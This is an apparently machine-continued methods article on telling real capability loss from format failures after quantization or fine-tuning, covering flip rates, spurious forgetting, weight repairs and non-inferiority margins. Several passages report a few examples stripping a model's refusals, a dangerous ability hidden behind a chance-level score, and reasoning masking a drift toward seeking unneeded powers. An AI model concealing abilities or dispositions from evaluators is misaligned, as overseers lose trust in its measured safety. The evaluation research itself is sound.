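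Suppose that model had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. It would lose 30 of those correct answers and change about 53 of its wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers became correct, it would gain 26, and its accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points.

The same account helps explain why harder tests had more flips. With this form of quantization, 8–16% of answers flipped on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, which was easier for the models. On GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps, 12–30% flipped under the 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips did significantly worse in MT-Bench's open conversations, so flips can be a sign of damage that doesn't show up in multiple-choice accuracy.

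Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that flips often occur without compression. Even at temperature zero, rounding errors can depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer processes at the same time, and a tiny difference can change an answer. They also point out that a fall of up to two points isn't necessarily negligible, since a paired test can show that a much smaller fall is real. The flip rate measures how much a model changed, but evaluators also need to compare losses with gains to know whether it got worse.

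*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision-making model, includes the control this objection calls for. It counted flips on 1,494 items and also reran the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and item orders to see how many answers flip without compression.

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, calculate how much turnover two accuracy scores can hide. If the scores are a and b, the share of questions that both models answer correctly lies between

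max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If a model scores 60% both before and after a change, the share of items it answers correctly both times can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so it could have forgotten up to 40% of the items and gained another 40%. In their most striking result, Vicuna-7B scored 52% on WinoGrande both before and after 6-bit quantization, but it was right both times on only 29.4% of the questions, so it forgot 22.6% and gained another 22.6%.

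This example illustrates the arithmetic well but is poor evidence about compression. WinoGrande has two options, so the model was barely above chance, and two unrelated guessers with the same score would both be right on 27% of items. The original models also seem to have been tested with a different setup from the compressed ones. Damage from compression should grow as the precision falls, but Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 81.1% to 64.2% on ARC at 8 bits, the mildest compression, and still scored 64.6% at 3 bits.

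The paper also wrongly equates an overlap of 68.2% with a flip rate of 31.8%. The remaining 31.8% includes questions that both models got wrong. The accuracies in that case, 80.8% and 71.0%, imply a flip rate of 15.4%, with 12.6% forgotten and 2.8% gained.

Counting flips still misses changes too small to alter an answer. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta et al., 2026) found that 4-bit quantization of a vision-language model flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers and barely changed accuracy. But quantization could shift the model's scores for "yes" and "no" towards the scores it gave when the researchers replaced the image input with an average one. This suggests the compressed model relied less on the picture, even where its answer stayed the same.

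An evaluator can measure such shifts with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the total variation is 0.2. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared this measure with flips in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. A flip is a change in the model's most probable next token, whether or not either token is right. The flip rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Total variation can therefore indicate, without an answer key, how many of a model's choices have changed on ordinary text, but not whether the new choices are worse.

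## Is the ability gone, or has the model stopped showing it?

A drop that is too large and too consistent to be noise can have several causes. The model may have lost the knowledge or skill. It may still have the ability, but the prompt no longer brings it out. Or it may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program marks wrong, which is called a format failure. All of these lower the score, so the evaluator has to read the replies to tell them apart.

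Tang and colleagues quote one reply that looks like a lapse in skill. Asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE, Qwen2.5-7B first answered 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, which allows for the two L's and the two E's. After fine-tuning to classify voice-assistant requests, it allowed only for the repeated E and answered 7!/2! = 2,520. The second answer is correctly formatted but mathematically wrong, so a more lenient scoring program wouldn't help.

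### A paragraph in place of "yes"

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* contains the clearest published example of a format failure. The fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5 was asked whether a picture showed C++ code and told to answer in a single word or phrase. It replied with a description of a 1950s UNIVAC computer. That reply earns no marks, but it doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the code. The reply mentions C++, although the model could have taken that from the question.

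The model probably learned this habit from its training data, in which the summaries of new facts averaged about 96 words, whereas the test required a "yes" or "no".

The researchers conclude that weaker instruction following also lowers scores on other benchmarks that require the answer to be yes, no or a letter. This would help explain why the model's MME total of 956.80 was below random guessing.

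However, a general test of instruction following is a poor guide to the size of this effect. In one variant of the experiment, the researchers added mechanically reworded copies of the training text. The resulting model scored slightly lower than the fully fine-tuned one on the instruction-following benchmark MIA-Bench (22.9 compared with 25.3), but much higher on MME (1,467 compared with 957). A model can fail to write the longer replies that MIA-Bench requires and still give the yes-or-no answers that MME requires. The evaluator therefore has to count unusable replies on each benchmark separately.

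### Opposite collapses in two models

Fu and colleagues report a less obvious case. Besides teaching models new facts from Wikipedia, they taught them altered answers to questions the models had previously answered correctly, such as Germany instead of Canada for an animal's habitat. The altered answers did more damage than the new facts, and in two of the runs the damage depended largely on the type of answer the benchmark required.

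| Benchmark | Answer required | InternVL2.5 before | After full fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL before | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Yes/no | 1,688.2 | 499.1 | 1,691.6 | 1,153.7 |
| POPE | Yes/no | 89.6 | 49.9 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| HallusionBench | Yes/no | 67.9 | 34.3 | 65.2 | 26.7 |
| MMBench | Letter | 82.4 | 74.0 | 82.2 | 9.1 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | Letter | 69.3 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 20.2 |
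| ScienceQA | Letter | 98.4 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 39.4 |

InternVL2.5's scores collapsed on the yes/no tests, but it kept most of its score on the letter tests. Qwen2.5-VL's scores collapsed on the letter tests, but it lost only 4.6 points on POPE.

Fu and colleagues attribute the damage to conflicts between the altered facts and what the models already knew. The opposite patterns suggest that much of the damage was in how the models answered. This is an inference from the published scores, not a finding of the paper, but several details support it.

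A model that could no longer tell whether a picture contains a dog would be unlikely to score 74.0 on MMBench, or 64.0 on questions about charts, maps and web pages. InternVL2.5's MME score of 499.1 is also almost exactly the 500 points a model would get on the perception scale by giving the same answer to every question. Its POPE score of 49.9 also matches what a model would get that way, if that score is an accuracy.

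The lowest MME score in the study is even harder to explain by a loss of visual ability. After ORPO, a form of preference optimisation, Qwen2.5-VL scored 184.4, the loss of "over 89%" that Fu and colleagues highlight. That averages 18.4 points per subtask, where each score is the sum of accuracy and accuracy+. Since accuracy+ can't exceed accuracy, the model answered between 9% and 18% of the questions correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

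The length of the replies is further evidence of this. On the altered facts, 35.2% of the fully fine-tuned InternVL2.5's replies contained the correct answer, but its F1 score was only 11.2. F1 measures the word overlap between a reply and the reference answer, so every extra word lowers it. The reference answers average about 1.5 words, so even if the replies containing the correct answer accounted for all of the F1 score, they would have to be about eight words long. When the unmodified model received the facts in its prompt, the two figures were almost equal (67.0% and 66.3), as they would be for short answers, so the fine-tuned model had apparently learned to reply in sentences.

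Other explanations remain possible:

- The match with 500 could be a coincidence. Suppose InternVL2.5 saw as well as before but gave readable answers to only 41% of the questions, at random. Its expected MME score would also be about 500.
- HallusionBench doesn't fit a simple account. It asks yes/no questions, and Qwen2.5-VL's score on it fell by more than half while POPE held up. After ORPO, InternVL2.5 showed the reverse, with 49.5 on POPE and 56.3 on HallusionBench. Either the wording of the prompts matters or some of the loss is real.
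- The models could have answered some of the letter questions from the text alone, so a good score on ScienceQA is weak evidence of sight. Running the modified model without the pictures would show how weak.
- Half of MME's perception subtasks test recognition of celebrities, posters, landmarks, scenes and artworks. Training on false facts about buildings and nature may have damaged some of that knowledge.

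Reading the replies to MME's questions would settle most of this. If they are sentences with no clear yes or no, the drop is a format failure. If the model says "yes" to both questions about nearly every picture, it is biased toward "yes" and may or may not still be able to use the picture. If it gives a balanced mix of "yes" and "no" and is right half the time, it has probably lost the ability to use the picture for such questions. For Qwen2.5-VL, the evaluator would check whether the replies to MMBench give the text of the right option without its letter, or repeat the same letter even when the options are reordered.

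### Facts that disappear and come back

A model can keep an ability even when its score collapses for reasons other than format failures. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that a model can seem to forget facts it still stores, which they call spurious forgetting.

In one experiment, researchers invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer, so that they knew exactly what the model could have learned. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

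To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves had no facts in common, so the retraining could remind the model how to answer such questions but couldn't supply the answers. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end. This is convincing evidence that the model had kept the facts, even though the retraining used half of a large dataset.

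The experiment on safety training is less convincing. Ten examples that taught LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to be absolutely obedient cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. But the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would score just as well. The result therefore doesn't show that the model regained its earlier ability to judge which requests to refuse.

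Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how facts can be hidden without being erased. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers that resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, then partly recovered although no fact from A had reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly.

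They reproduced this in a small network that stores each fact as a link between a key (the person) and a value (the answer). The key of fact i is

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

where μ is a direction that all keys share, e is a direction specific to that fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. When the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the training updates agree with one another and push every stored fact in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. This common shift favours the new kind of answer, so the facts in A lose out. Their positions relative to one another barely change. Even at the bottom of the collapse, the network still ranked the correct answer first among A's possible answers for most of these facts.

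The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which rescales each internal state to a fixed size. A large shift common to all the states therefore shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reduces it and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline.

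When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift from a Transformer trained on the biographies, the collapse disappeared. In an ordinary pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. A score from one point in training can therefore be misleading. If the evaluator has saved versions from several stages of fine-tuning, testing them all may show that a loss is already reversing.

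Both studies used simple facts with known answers. They show that forgetting can be spurious, but not how often it is when a large model appears to lose some of its ability in mathematics or conversation.

### Checks in order of cost

An evaluator can narrow down the cause with seven checks. The first three need only the replies the models have already given. Every check should include the base model, because a more lenient scoring rule or a better prompt may raise its score too.

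1. Count the replies from which the scoring program couldn't extract a valid answer, including those cut off at the length limit. If unreadable replies earn nothing, the score is the share of readable replies times the accuracy on those replies. Suppose the base model is always readable and scores 80%, while the modified model is readable half the time and scores 39%. It was right on 78% of its readable replies, so unreadable ones explain nearly all of the drop. The readable questions may be easier than the others, so the base model's accuracy on the same questions is the fairest comparison.

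2. Tabulate how often the model says "yes", "no" and each letter, and compare this with the answer key. For yes/no questions, separate those where the right answer is "yes" from those where it is "no". A model that says "yes" to 95% of the first kind and 75% of the second has an accuracy of only 60%, but it can clearly tell them apart to some extent.

3. Score the same replies again with a more lenient rule, or have another model judge what each reply means. A strict rule might accept only "Yes", and a lenient one also "Yes, there is a dog". The difference between the strict and lenient scores estimates how much of the loss comes from format. Lenient rules make their own mistakes. A program that looks for a letter may read "A dog is sitting on the grass" as option A, and one that looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply will accept "It is not Germany". Someone should read a sample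 of the replies on which the two rules disagree.

4. Add a few solved examples to the prompt, with as many "yes" answers as "no" answers and on content unrelated to the test. Palit and colleagues cite work by Kotha and colleagues from 2024 in which a different prompt restored abilities that had seemed lost. If the score recovers, the ability was there. If it doesn't, the ability may still be there, because a heavily fine-tuned model can ignore examples.

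5. Compare the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers. The evaluator can do this without letting the model write anything, so a habit of writing long replies matters less. The probabilities also help separate bias from blindness. If the biased model in the second check prefers "yes" more strongly when "yes" is right, a higher threshold for "yes" will improve its accuracy. With normally distributed preferences of equal spread, the best threshold would raise it from 60% to about 69%. The evaluator has to choose the threshold on separate questions. This check says nothing about whether the model can still write out a solution.

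6. Ask for the same content in another format, and compare chance-corrected scores. A model that fails yes/no questions about signs but picks the right words from four options can still read them.

7. Attempt a light repair by fine-tuning the modified model on a few examples of the required kind of answer, and test it on questions that share no facts with them. A useful control is a model that never had the ability, such as a much smaller one. If the same repair raises its score just as much, the repair is teaching the ability and not uncovering it.

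The size of the repair should depend on where the problem lies. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that retraining the output layers is enough when training has disturbed only the first few tokens of the answer. If such a small repair works, the model probably learned little from it.

Some benchmarks already include a strict and a lenient score. IFEval's strict score checks the reply as the model wrote it. Its loose score also accepts a reply that follows the instruction once the scoring program removes formatting marks, an opening line such as "Sure, here it is", or a closing line. In a study of repairing fine-tuned models, Abro and Tahir average the two scores into one. That is reasonable for a summary, but it hides the difference between the scores, which would help diagnose a drop.

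### What two repairs recovered

Abro and Tahir's repair needs no training. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the change made by fine-tuning. They then use singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into components of different strengths. They discard the weak components, which they regard as noise from training, and add the strong ones to the base weights. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. In one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, they kept only 30 of 3,072 components.

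Tang and colleagues leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attach a small side network that corrects the model's last internal state before it chooses each word. A second network, trained using models fine-tuned on other subjects, generates the side network's weights from the way fine-tuning has changed the model's activations.

These results include successes and failures of both methods:

| Repair | Model and what it was fine-tuned on | Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
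|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abro and Tahir | Qwen3.5-4B, medical questions | GSM8K | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 |
| Abro and Tahir | Qwen3.5-4B, medical questions | Math-500 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 60.0 |
| Abro and Tahir | Qwen3.5-4B, WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge | 86.4 | 63.1 | 74.2 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, voice-assistant commands | MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, contract clauses | HumanEval | 56.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |
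| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, contract clauses | MMLU | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |

Fine-tuning had lowered 30 scores by at least three points, and Abro and Tahir's method recovered 80.9% of the loss on average. The models also kept 97.3% of their scores on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

The medical model's raw scores already suggested that it could still do arithmetic. It solved hardly any GSM8K problems but a quarter of the much harder Math-500 problems. The two tests use different prompts and mark the final answer differently, so a format failure is a likely explanation for the low GSM8K score. The GSM8K prompt already contained eight worked solutions, which shows that adding examples doesn't always help.

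Recovery by this method is limited evidence that the fine-tuned model kept the ability, because the method has access to the base model. Restoring all the original weights would recover 100% of every loss without revealing anything about the fine-tuned model. The result does show that the damage was largely separable from the new medical skill, since the model scored 75.3% on the medical questions before the repair and 75.5% after it. It doesn't show that a user with only the fine-tuned model could get the arithmetic back.

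The recovery also doesn't confirm that the discarded components were noise. A plain average of the base and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3% of the losses, although it kept less of what the models had gained on other tests. The repair also caused some losses. Qwen3.5-4B's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 86.4% to 89.9% after fine-tuning on WikiQA, then fell to 78.7% after the repair. Abro and Tahir trained each model only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary with a different training seed.

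Tang and colleagues report that their repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average general score. Going by the individual scores, the fine-tuned models were at about 82% before the repair, so it closed roughly three fifths of the gap. It closed only about half the gap on the three tests that require written answers, where the average over six models was 43.9 before fine-tuning, 14.0 after it and 28.6 after the repair.

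This method doesn't require restoring the base weights, but it trains on the same types of question as the benchmarks, so some of the recovery may be new learning. The MATH result, a rise from 0.0 to 35.8, is better evidence than most that an ability survived. The side network adds only 0.13% to the model's size, so it seems more likely to have redirected an existing skill in mathematics than to have taught a new one. The control with a model that never had the skill would test this.

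A failed repair doesn't prove that an ability is gone, either. After the repair, the Llama model in the last row still scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, the same repair raised its score from 40.1 to 49.5, and its original score was 54.7. The evaluation compares the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU, but on ARC-Challenge it compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The model might have kept the knowledge and lost the link between an answer and its letter. Testing MMLU with the full answer texts would be an easy way to check this.

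### Does the cause matter to the user?

One objection is that a format failure still counts as a failure. If a company's software needs a "yes" or "no" and receives a paragraph about early computers, the company can't use the answer, even if the model recognised the code. The prompt also told the model to answer in a single word or phrase, and users rely on the ability to follow such instructions. An evaluator who replaced the strict score with the lenient one would hide a real loss.

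The objection is right that the strict score describes the model as people will use it, so that score should stay in the results if its rules resemble those of the intended use. But a benchmark program may be stricter than any user, for example if it rejects "Yes." because of the full stop. The lenient score is then closer to what users will experience.

The cause still matters for deciding what to do next. A developer may be able to fix a format failure with a different prompt or a few hundred training examples, but lost knowledge may require repeating the fine-tuning with some of the old data mixed in. The cause also affects how to interpret research. Fu and colleagues conclude that altering known facts is more destructive than adding new ones. If unreadable replies caused most of the difference, the finding would be about how the two kinds of training changed the models' answering style,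 and a different answer format in the training data might remove the difference.

In safety work, mistaking a hidden ability for a lost one can be dangerous. Suppose a developer tries to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a weapon, and its score on a test of that knowledge falls to chance. If the model has only stopped choosing the right letter, someone could recover the knowledge with another prompt or a little fine-tuning. An evaluator should therefore rely on the highest score that any of the seven checks can produce when claiming that a dangerous ability is gone, and on the strict score under ordinary conditions when claiming that a useful ability is intact.

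## When is it fair to report that nothing was lost?

An evaluator can fairly claim that a model kept its abilities after ruling out any loss larger than the most they decided beforehand to accept. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. InternVL2.5's 1.5-point drop on MMMU in *MMKU-Bench* isn't significant, but its standard error is about 1.7 points, so a true loss of 4 points, a seventh of the model's advantage over guessing, would also fit the result.

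A smaller benchmark makes it easier to find no significant difference, because noise can hide even large losses. In an ordinary significance test, the evaluator assumes that nothing changed and looks for evidence of a change. To claim that the model kept its abilities, the evaluator has to start from the assumption that the modification did unacceptable damage and look for evidence that the damage was smaller than that.

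In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. About 71% were too small to show either that the scores differed significantly or that they differed by less than two points. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had caused little or no loss. None came with a maximum acceptable loss set in advance or with the individual answers readers would need to check the claim.

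### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test begins with the margin m, the largest loss that the evaluator will accept. After testing both models, the evaluator calculates

lower bound = change in score − 1.645 × standard error of the change

This is a one-sided 95% bound, so a true change below it would be surprising. The evaluator can claim retention if the bound is above −m.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,319 questions before and after fine-tuning. It now misses 60 that it used to get right and gets right 50 that it used to miss. The score changes by −0.8 points with a paired standard error of 0.8, so the lower bound is about −2.1. The claim of retention passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. Failing means only that the evaluator can't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. With the same rates on 100 questions, the bound would be about −5.5.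 An ordinary test would find no significant difference at either sample size.

The evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen a bound of −2.1 can choose a margin of 3 so that the model passes. Publishing the bound along with the verdict lets readers apply their own margin.

*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026), for example, describes a method that shortens users' prompts before a language model answers them. Answer quality didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21), but the researchers also ran a non-inferiority test with a preset margin of 1 point, or 6.7% of the scale, and the method passed (p = 0.010). The published statistics imply a loss of about 0.35 points with an upper bound of about 0.8, so the method would have failed with a margin of half a point.

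A real loss can also be small enough to accept. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B with its working memory stored at lower precision. Over about 20,000 questions, its score fell by 0.29 points with a standard error of 0.14, a significant drop in their pooled test. The lower bound on the change is about −0.5 points, so the model would also pass as retained if the margin were 1 point. "Retained" therefore means only that any loss is within the margin.

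An equivalence test is stricter, because the evaluator must also rule out a gain larger than the margin m. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. Non-inferiority is normally the right test for retention, since a gain does no harm, but equivalence is the right test for a claim that a modification left the model unchanged.

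### How many questions the claim needs

If a modification does no net damage, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

where d is the share of questions on which the two models differ in being right or wrong. If d is 10% and m is 2 points, n is about 1,500. A margin of 1 point needs four times as many. So does a margin of 2 points if the modification really costs 1 point, because the test then has to distinguish that loss from the margin, and m in the formula becomes m minus the true loss.

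The formula doesn't directly include a benchmark's difficulty. Singh measured d for compressed models and calculated how many questions are needed for a margin of 2 points.

| Benchmark | Typical d | Questions needed | Questions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 14,042 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,319 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 541 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 198 in the Diamond version |

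GPQA is the hardest of the four benchmarks for most models, but it needs the fewest questions because compression changed fewer of the models' results on it. Even so, GPQA-Diamond has far too few questions for a 2-point margin.

Singh presents these numbers as sufficient for an equivalence test with 80% power, but the formula gives that power only for a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test can fail in either direction, so its chance of passing would be about 60%. Raising that to 80% would take about 39% more questions.

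Fine-tuning can change many more answers than compression does. In Shemla and colleagues' experiment with tool training, 25 of Gemma's 100 answers switched between right and wrong. At that rate, it takes nearly 3,900 questions to show that any loss is smaller than a 2-point margin.

An evaluator who can't get more questions can have the model answer each one several times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

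Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping questions whose result rarely changes. They ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on MMLU-Pro and removed the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86% of the questions whose result changed under 4-bit compression. Dropping questions this way is riskier for testing fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning may erase facts that the base model had always recalled correctly, and the questions about those facts would no longer be in the test.

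A claim that every ability survived requires the model to pass every test. The claim needs no correction for the number of tests, because a single failure rules it out. But if the model has lost nothing and has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it will pass all six only 26% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires nearly twice as many questions in each test.

### Choosing the margin

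A margin, like a severity threshold, is best based on the intended use. For a company that reads 10,000 delivery labels a day, a loss of 2 points means 200 more misread labels a day. The company can work out what those errors would cost and decide whether it can accept the loss.

Researchers without a particular use in mind have chosen margins in other ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it compares differed by 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human graders.

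A margin based only on noise is harder to defend. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) counts compression as "task-lossless" if accuracy stays within sampling variance. Sampling variance is larger on a shorter test, so such a standard permits larger losses when the evidence is weaker. The evaluator should instead choose the margin based on the model's intended use, and use the noise to decide how many questions to ask.

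Even a good method can pass or fail depending on the size of the margin. In *InstructReplay* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on new facts lowered general scores by 28 points on average, while the paper's own method lowered them by 2.4. The first result would fail under any sensible margin. The second would fail with a margin of 2 points but could pass with a margin of 3 if the measurement were precise enough.

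Each family of abilities should have its own margin and be judged separately, because different methods damage different abilities. *CFA* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that lost 94.1% of its score on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, after one kind of reinforcement learning. A test of counting objects would not have revealed this collapse, although counting did collapse under other training methods.

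To treat different scales alike, the evaluator can set the margin in chance-corrected units and convert it back. This is what a loss of 4% of the distance between chance and full marks means on five scales:

| Scale | Chance to full marks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact written answer | 100 points | 4 points |
| Four options | 75 points | 3 points |
| Two options | 50 points | 2 points |
| MME, perception | 1,250 points | 50 points |
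| MME, total | 1,750 points | 70 points |

Because of the conversion, tests with few options need more questions to measure a loss with the same precision. If the same share of answers changes, a two-option test needs four times as many questions as a test with written answers.

On MME, the lower bound and the standard error both come from bootstrapping whole pictures. The lower bound is the value that only 5% of the resampled changes fall below. The standard error of the change has to be about 20 points or less for a good chance of passing with a margin of 50 points. It can be as high as 65 for two unrelated models, so a margin of 50 is realistic only if the modified model still gives the same answers as its base model on most pictures.

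### Can the test detect a loss at all?

A passed test is more convincing if the same test has caught known damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes such checks in its study of ways to run models more cheaply. A language model scored replies to 220 prompts in five subject areas on a scale from 1 to 7. Kaplan chose a margin of 0.3 points before the run.

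To check for false alarms, Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B twice. The average ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. Another check used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model accepts or rejects it. Under the strict acceptance rule, the output should be statistically the same as the full model's, so a difference in ratings would point to a software bug. This check exposed two bugs during development.

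To check whether the test would miss a loss, Kaplan included two shortcuts that skip the network's later layers and had lowered scores by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier measurements. Both losses appeared in the new run in the right order, but they were larger than expected, at 1.07 and 1.67 points. Kaplan attributes the difference to generating the replies differently and adding harder problems.

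Storing the weights in 3 bits lowered the average rating by 0.70 points. The loss ranged from 0.09 on simple arithmetic to 1.11 on difficult mathematics and programming, so no single conclusion would fit both. Even the small loss on arithmetic is only weak evidence that the ability was preserved, because the unmodified model got the top rating on every arithmetic prompt.

With 4-bit weights, the average changed by +0.01 points, well within the 0.3-point margin. Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit model was indistinguishable from the original at that margin in every subject area, but the published intervals support this for only three of the five. In Chinese, the rating changed by −0.16 points with a lower bound of about −0.38, so the true loss could be larger than the margin. On the difficult problems, the rating rose by 0.24 points. This passes a non-inferiority test but not an equivalence test,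 because the true gain could also be larger than the margin.

### Reasoning can hide a change

A month later, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied the approach to changes in behaviour. Kaplan mainly studied Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers or reply directly. Copies of the model were fine-tuned on 6,000 medical questions and answers, with a varying share of subtly harmful answers (the "dose"). All copies received the same amount of training, and the reference copy was trained only on correct answers, so any difference came from the harmful content.

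One set of tests measured whether the model would decline resources or powers its task didn't require. It had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and Kaplan treated all six wordings of a question as one independent unit.

The test gave few false alarms. Kaplan sampled each of 40 models and settings twice, and the two samples differed significantly in two cases, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The automatic scorer accounted for only 2–16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from the model's own variation, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the scorer. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect was about 3 points with reasoning on and 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning off.

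These are the changes, in percentage points, in how often the model gave the desired answer:

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At 75%, the test with reasoning on put the shift within 3 points of zero. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that almost nothing changed. Yet the same weights gave the desired answer 30 points less often with reasoning off. Similarly, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

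In a separate run at the 75% dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change, reducing the shift from 21 points to 5. Part of this reduction is a ceiling effect, because reasoning also raised the reference model's rate of desired answers from 84% to 94%, which left less room for differences. But a ceiling effect can't account for a gap of 30 points.

The bounds with reasoning on are somewhat less certain than they look. Kaplan ran some of those models on different servers, which could shift the results by up to 3 points. Kaplan also chose the ±5-point band for "no change" after taking the measurements.

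In capability tests, a bound applies only to the settings tested. If users can turn reasoning off or shorten it, the evaluator should test the model both ways. The evaluator should also count replies that run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Kaplan discarded these and asked again, which is reasonable for studying the content of the answers but would hide a real loss in a capability test. The copy of Qwen trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the questions, while the unmodified model almost never did.

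Kaplan hasn't shown that reasoning hides losses of knowledge or skill. The original plan included tests of task quality, but Kaplan never ran them. Reasoning could help a damaged model notice its mistakes or give it more steps in which to make them. To help settle this, a researcher could fine-tune copies of a model on arithmetic problems, giving each copy a larger share of wrong solutions than the last, then test each copy with reasoning on and off. This would also show how small a loss of arithmetic skill the battery can detect.

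### A complete run on an invented model

Suppose a museum fine-tunes a vision-language model to write catalogue entries from photographs of pottery. Staff will also use it to read old labels, answer questions about pictures and check the arithmetic in inventories. The museum and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The evaluator chooses five benchmarks and writes down the margins before running the fine-tuned model. The default margin is 4% of the distance between chance and a perfect score. For reading text it is 3%, because misread labels would end up in the catalogue. IFEval has no fixed chance score, so its margin is 4 raw points. The benchmarks don't cover code or other languages, so the museum can't claim anything about those.

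To measure noise, the evaluator runs the base model twice with the same settings and finds no significant difference on any benchmark. From the number of answers that changed, they guess that fine-tuning will change about 15% of the results on MMMU. Testing for a 3-point margin would then require about 1,030 questions, but MMMU has 900, so the evaluator knows in advance that this test may be inconclusive. They also run a 3-bit copy of the base model that lost 7 points on GSM8K in an earlier test, and the battery detects that loss.

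**Main run.** For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the change and its 90% interval, whose lower end is the one-sided 95% bound. The verdict follows from these rules:

- If the lower end is above −m, the ability is *retained*.
- If it isn't, and the upper end is below zero, there is a real drop that may be too large. The evaluator checks the format of the replies. If the same replies pass the margin once a judge has scored what they mean, the verdict is *format changed*. Otherwise it is *lost*.
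- In all other cases, the verdict is *cannot tell*.

| Ability and benchmark | Margin | Forgotten / gained | Change | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text (OCRBench, 1,000 questions) | 3 | 31 / 27 | −0.4 | −1.7 to +0.9 | Retained |
| Subject knowledge (MMMU, 900) | 3 | 76 / 61 | −1.7 | −3.8 to +0.5 | Cannot tell |
| Mathematics, reasoning on (GSM8K, 1,319) | 4 | 24 / 20 | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | Retained |
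| Mathematics, reasoning off (GSM8K, 1,319) | 4 | 190 / 78 | −8.5 | −10.5 to −6.5 | Lost |
| Instruction following (IFEval, 541) | 4 | 47 / 18 | −5.4 | −7.8 to −2.9 | Lost |
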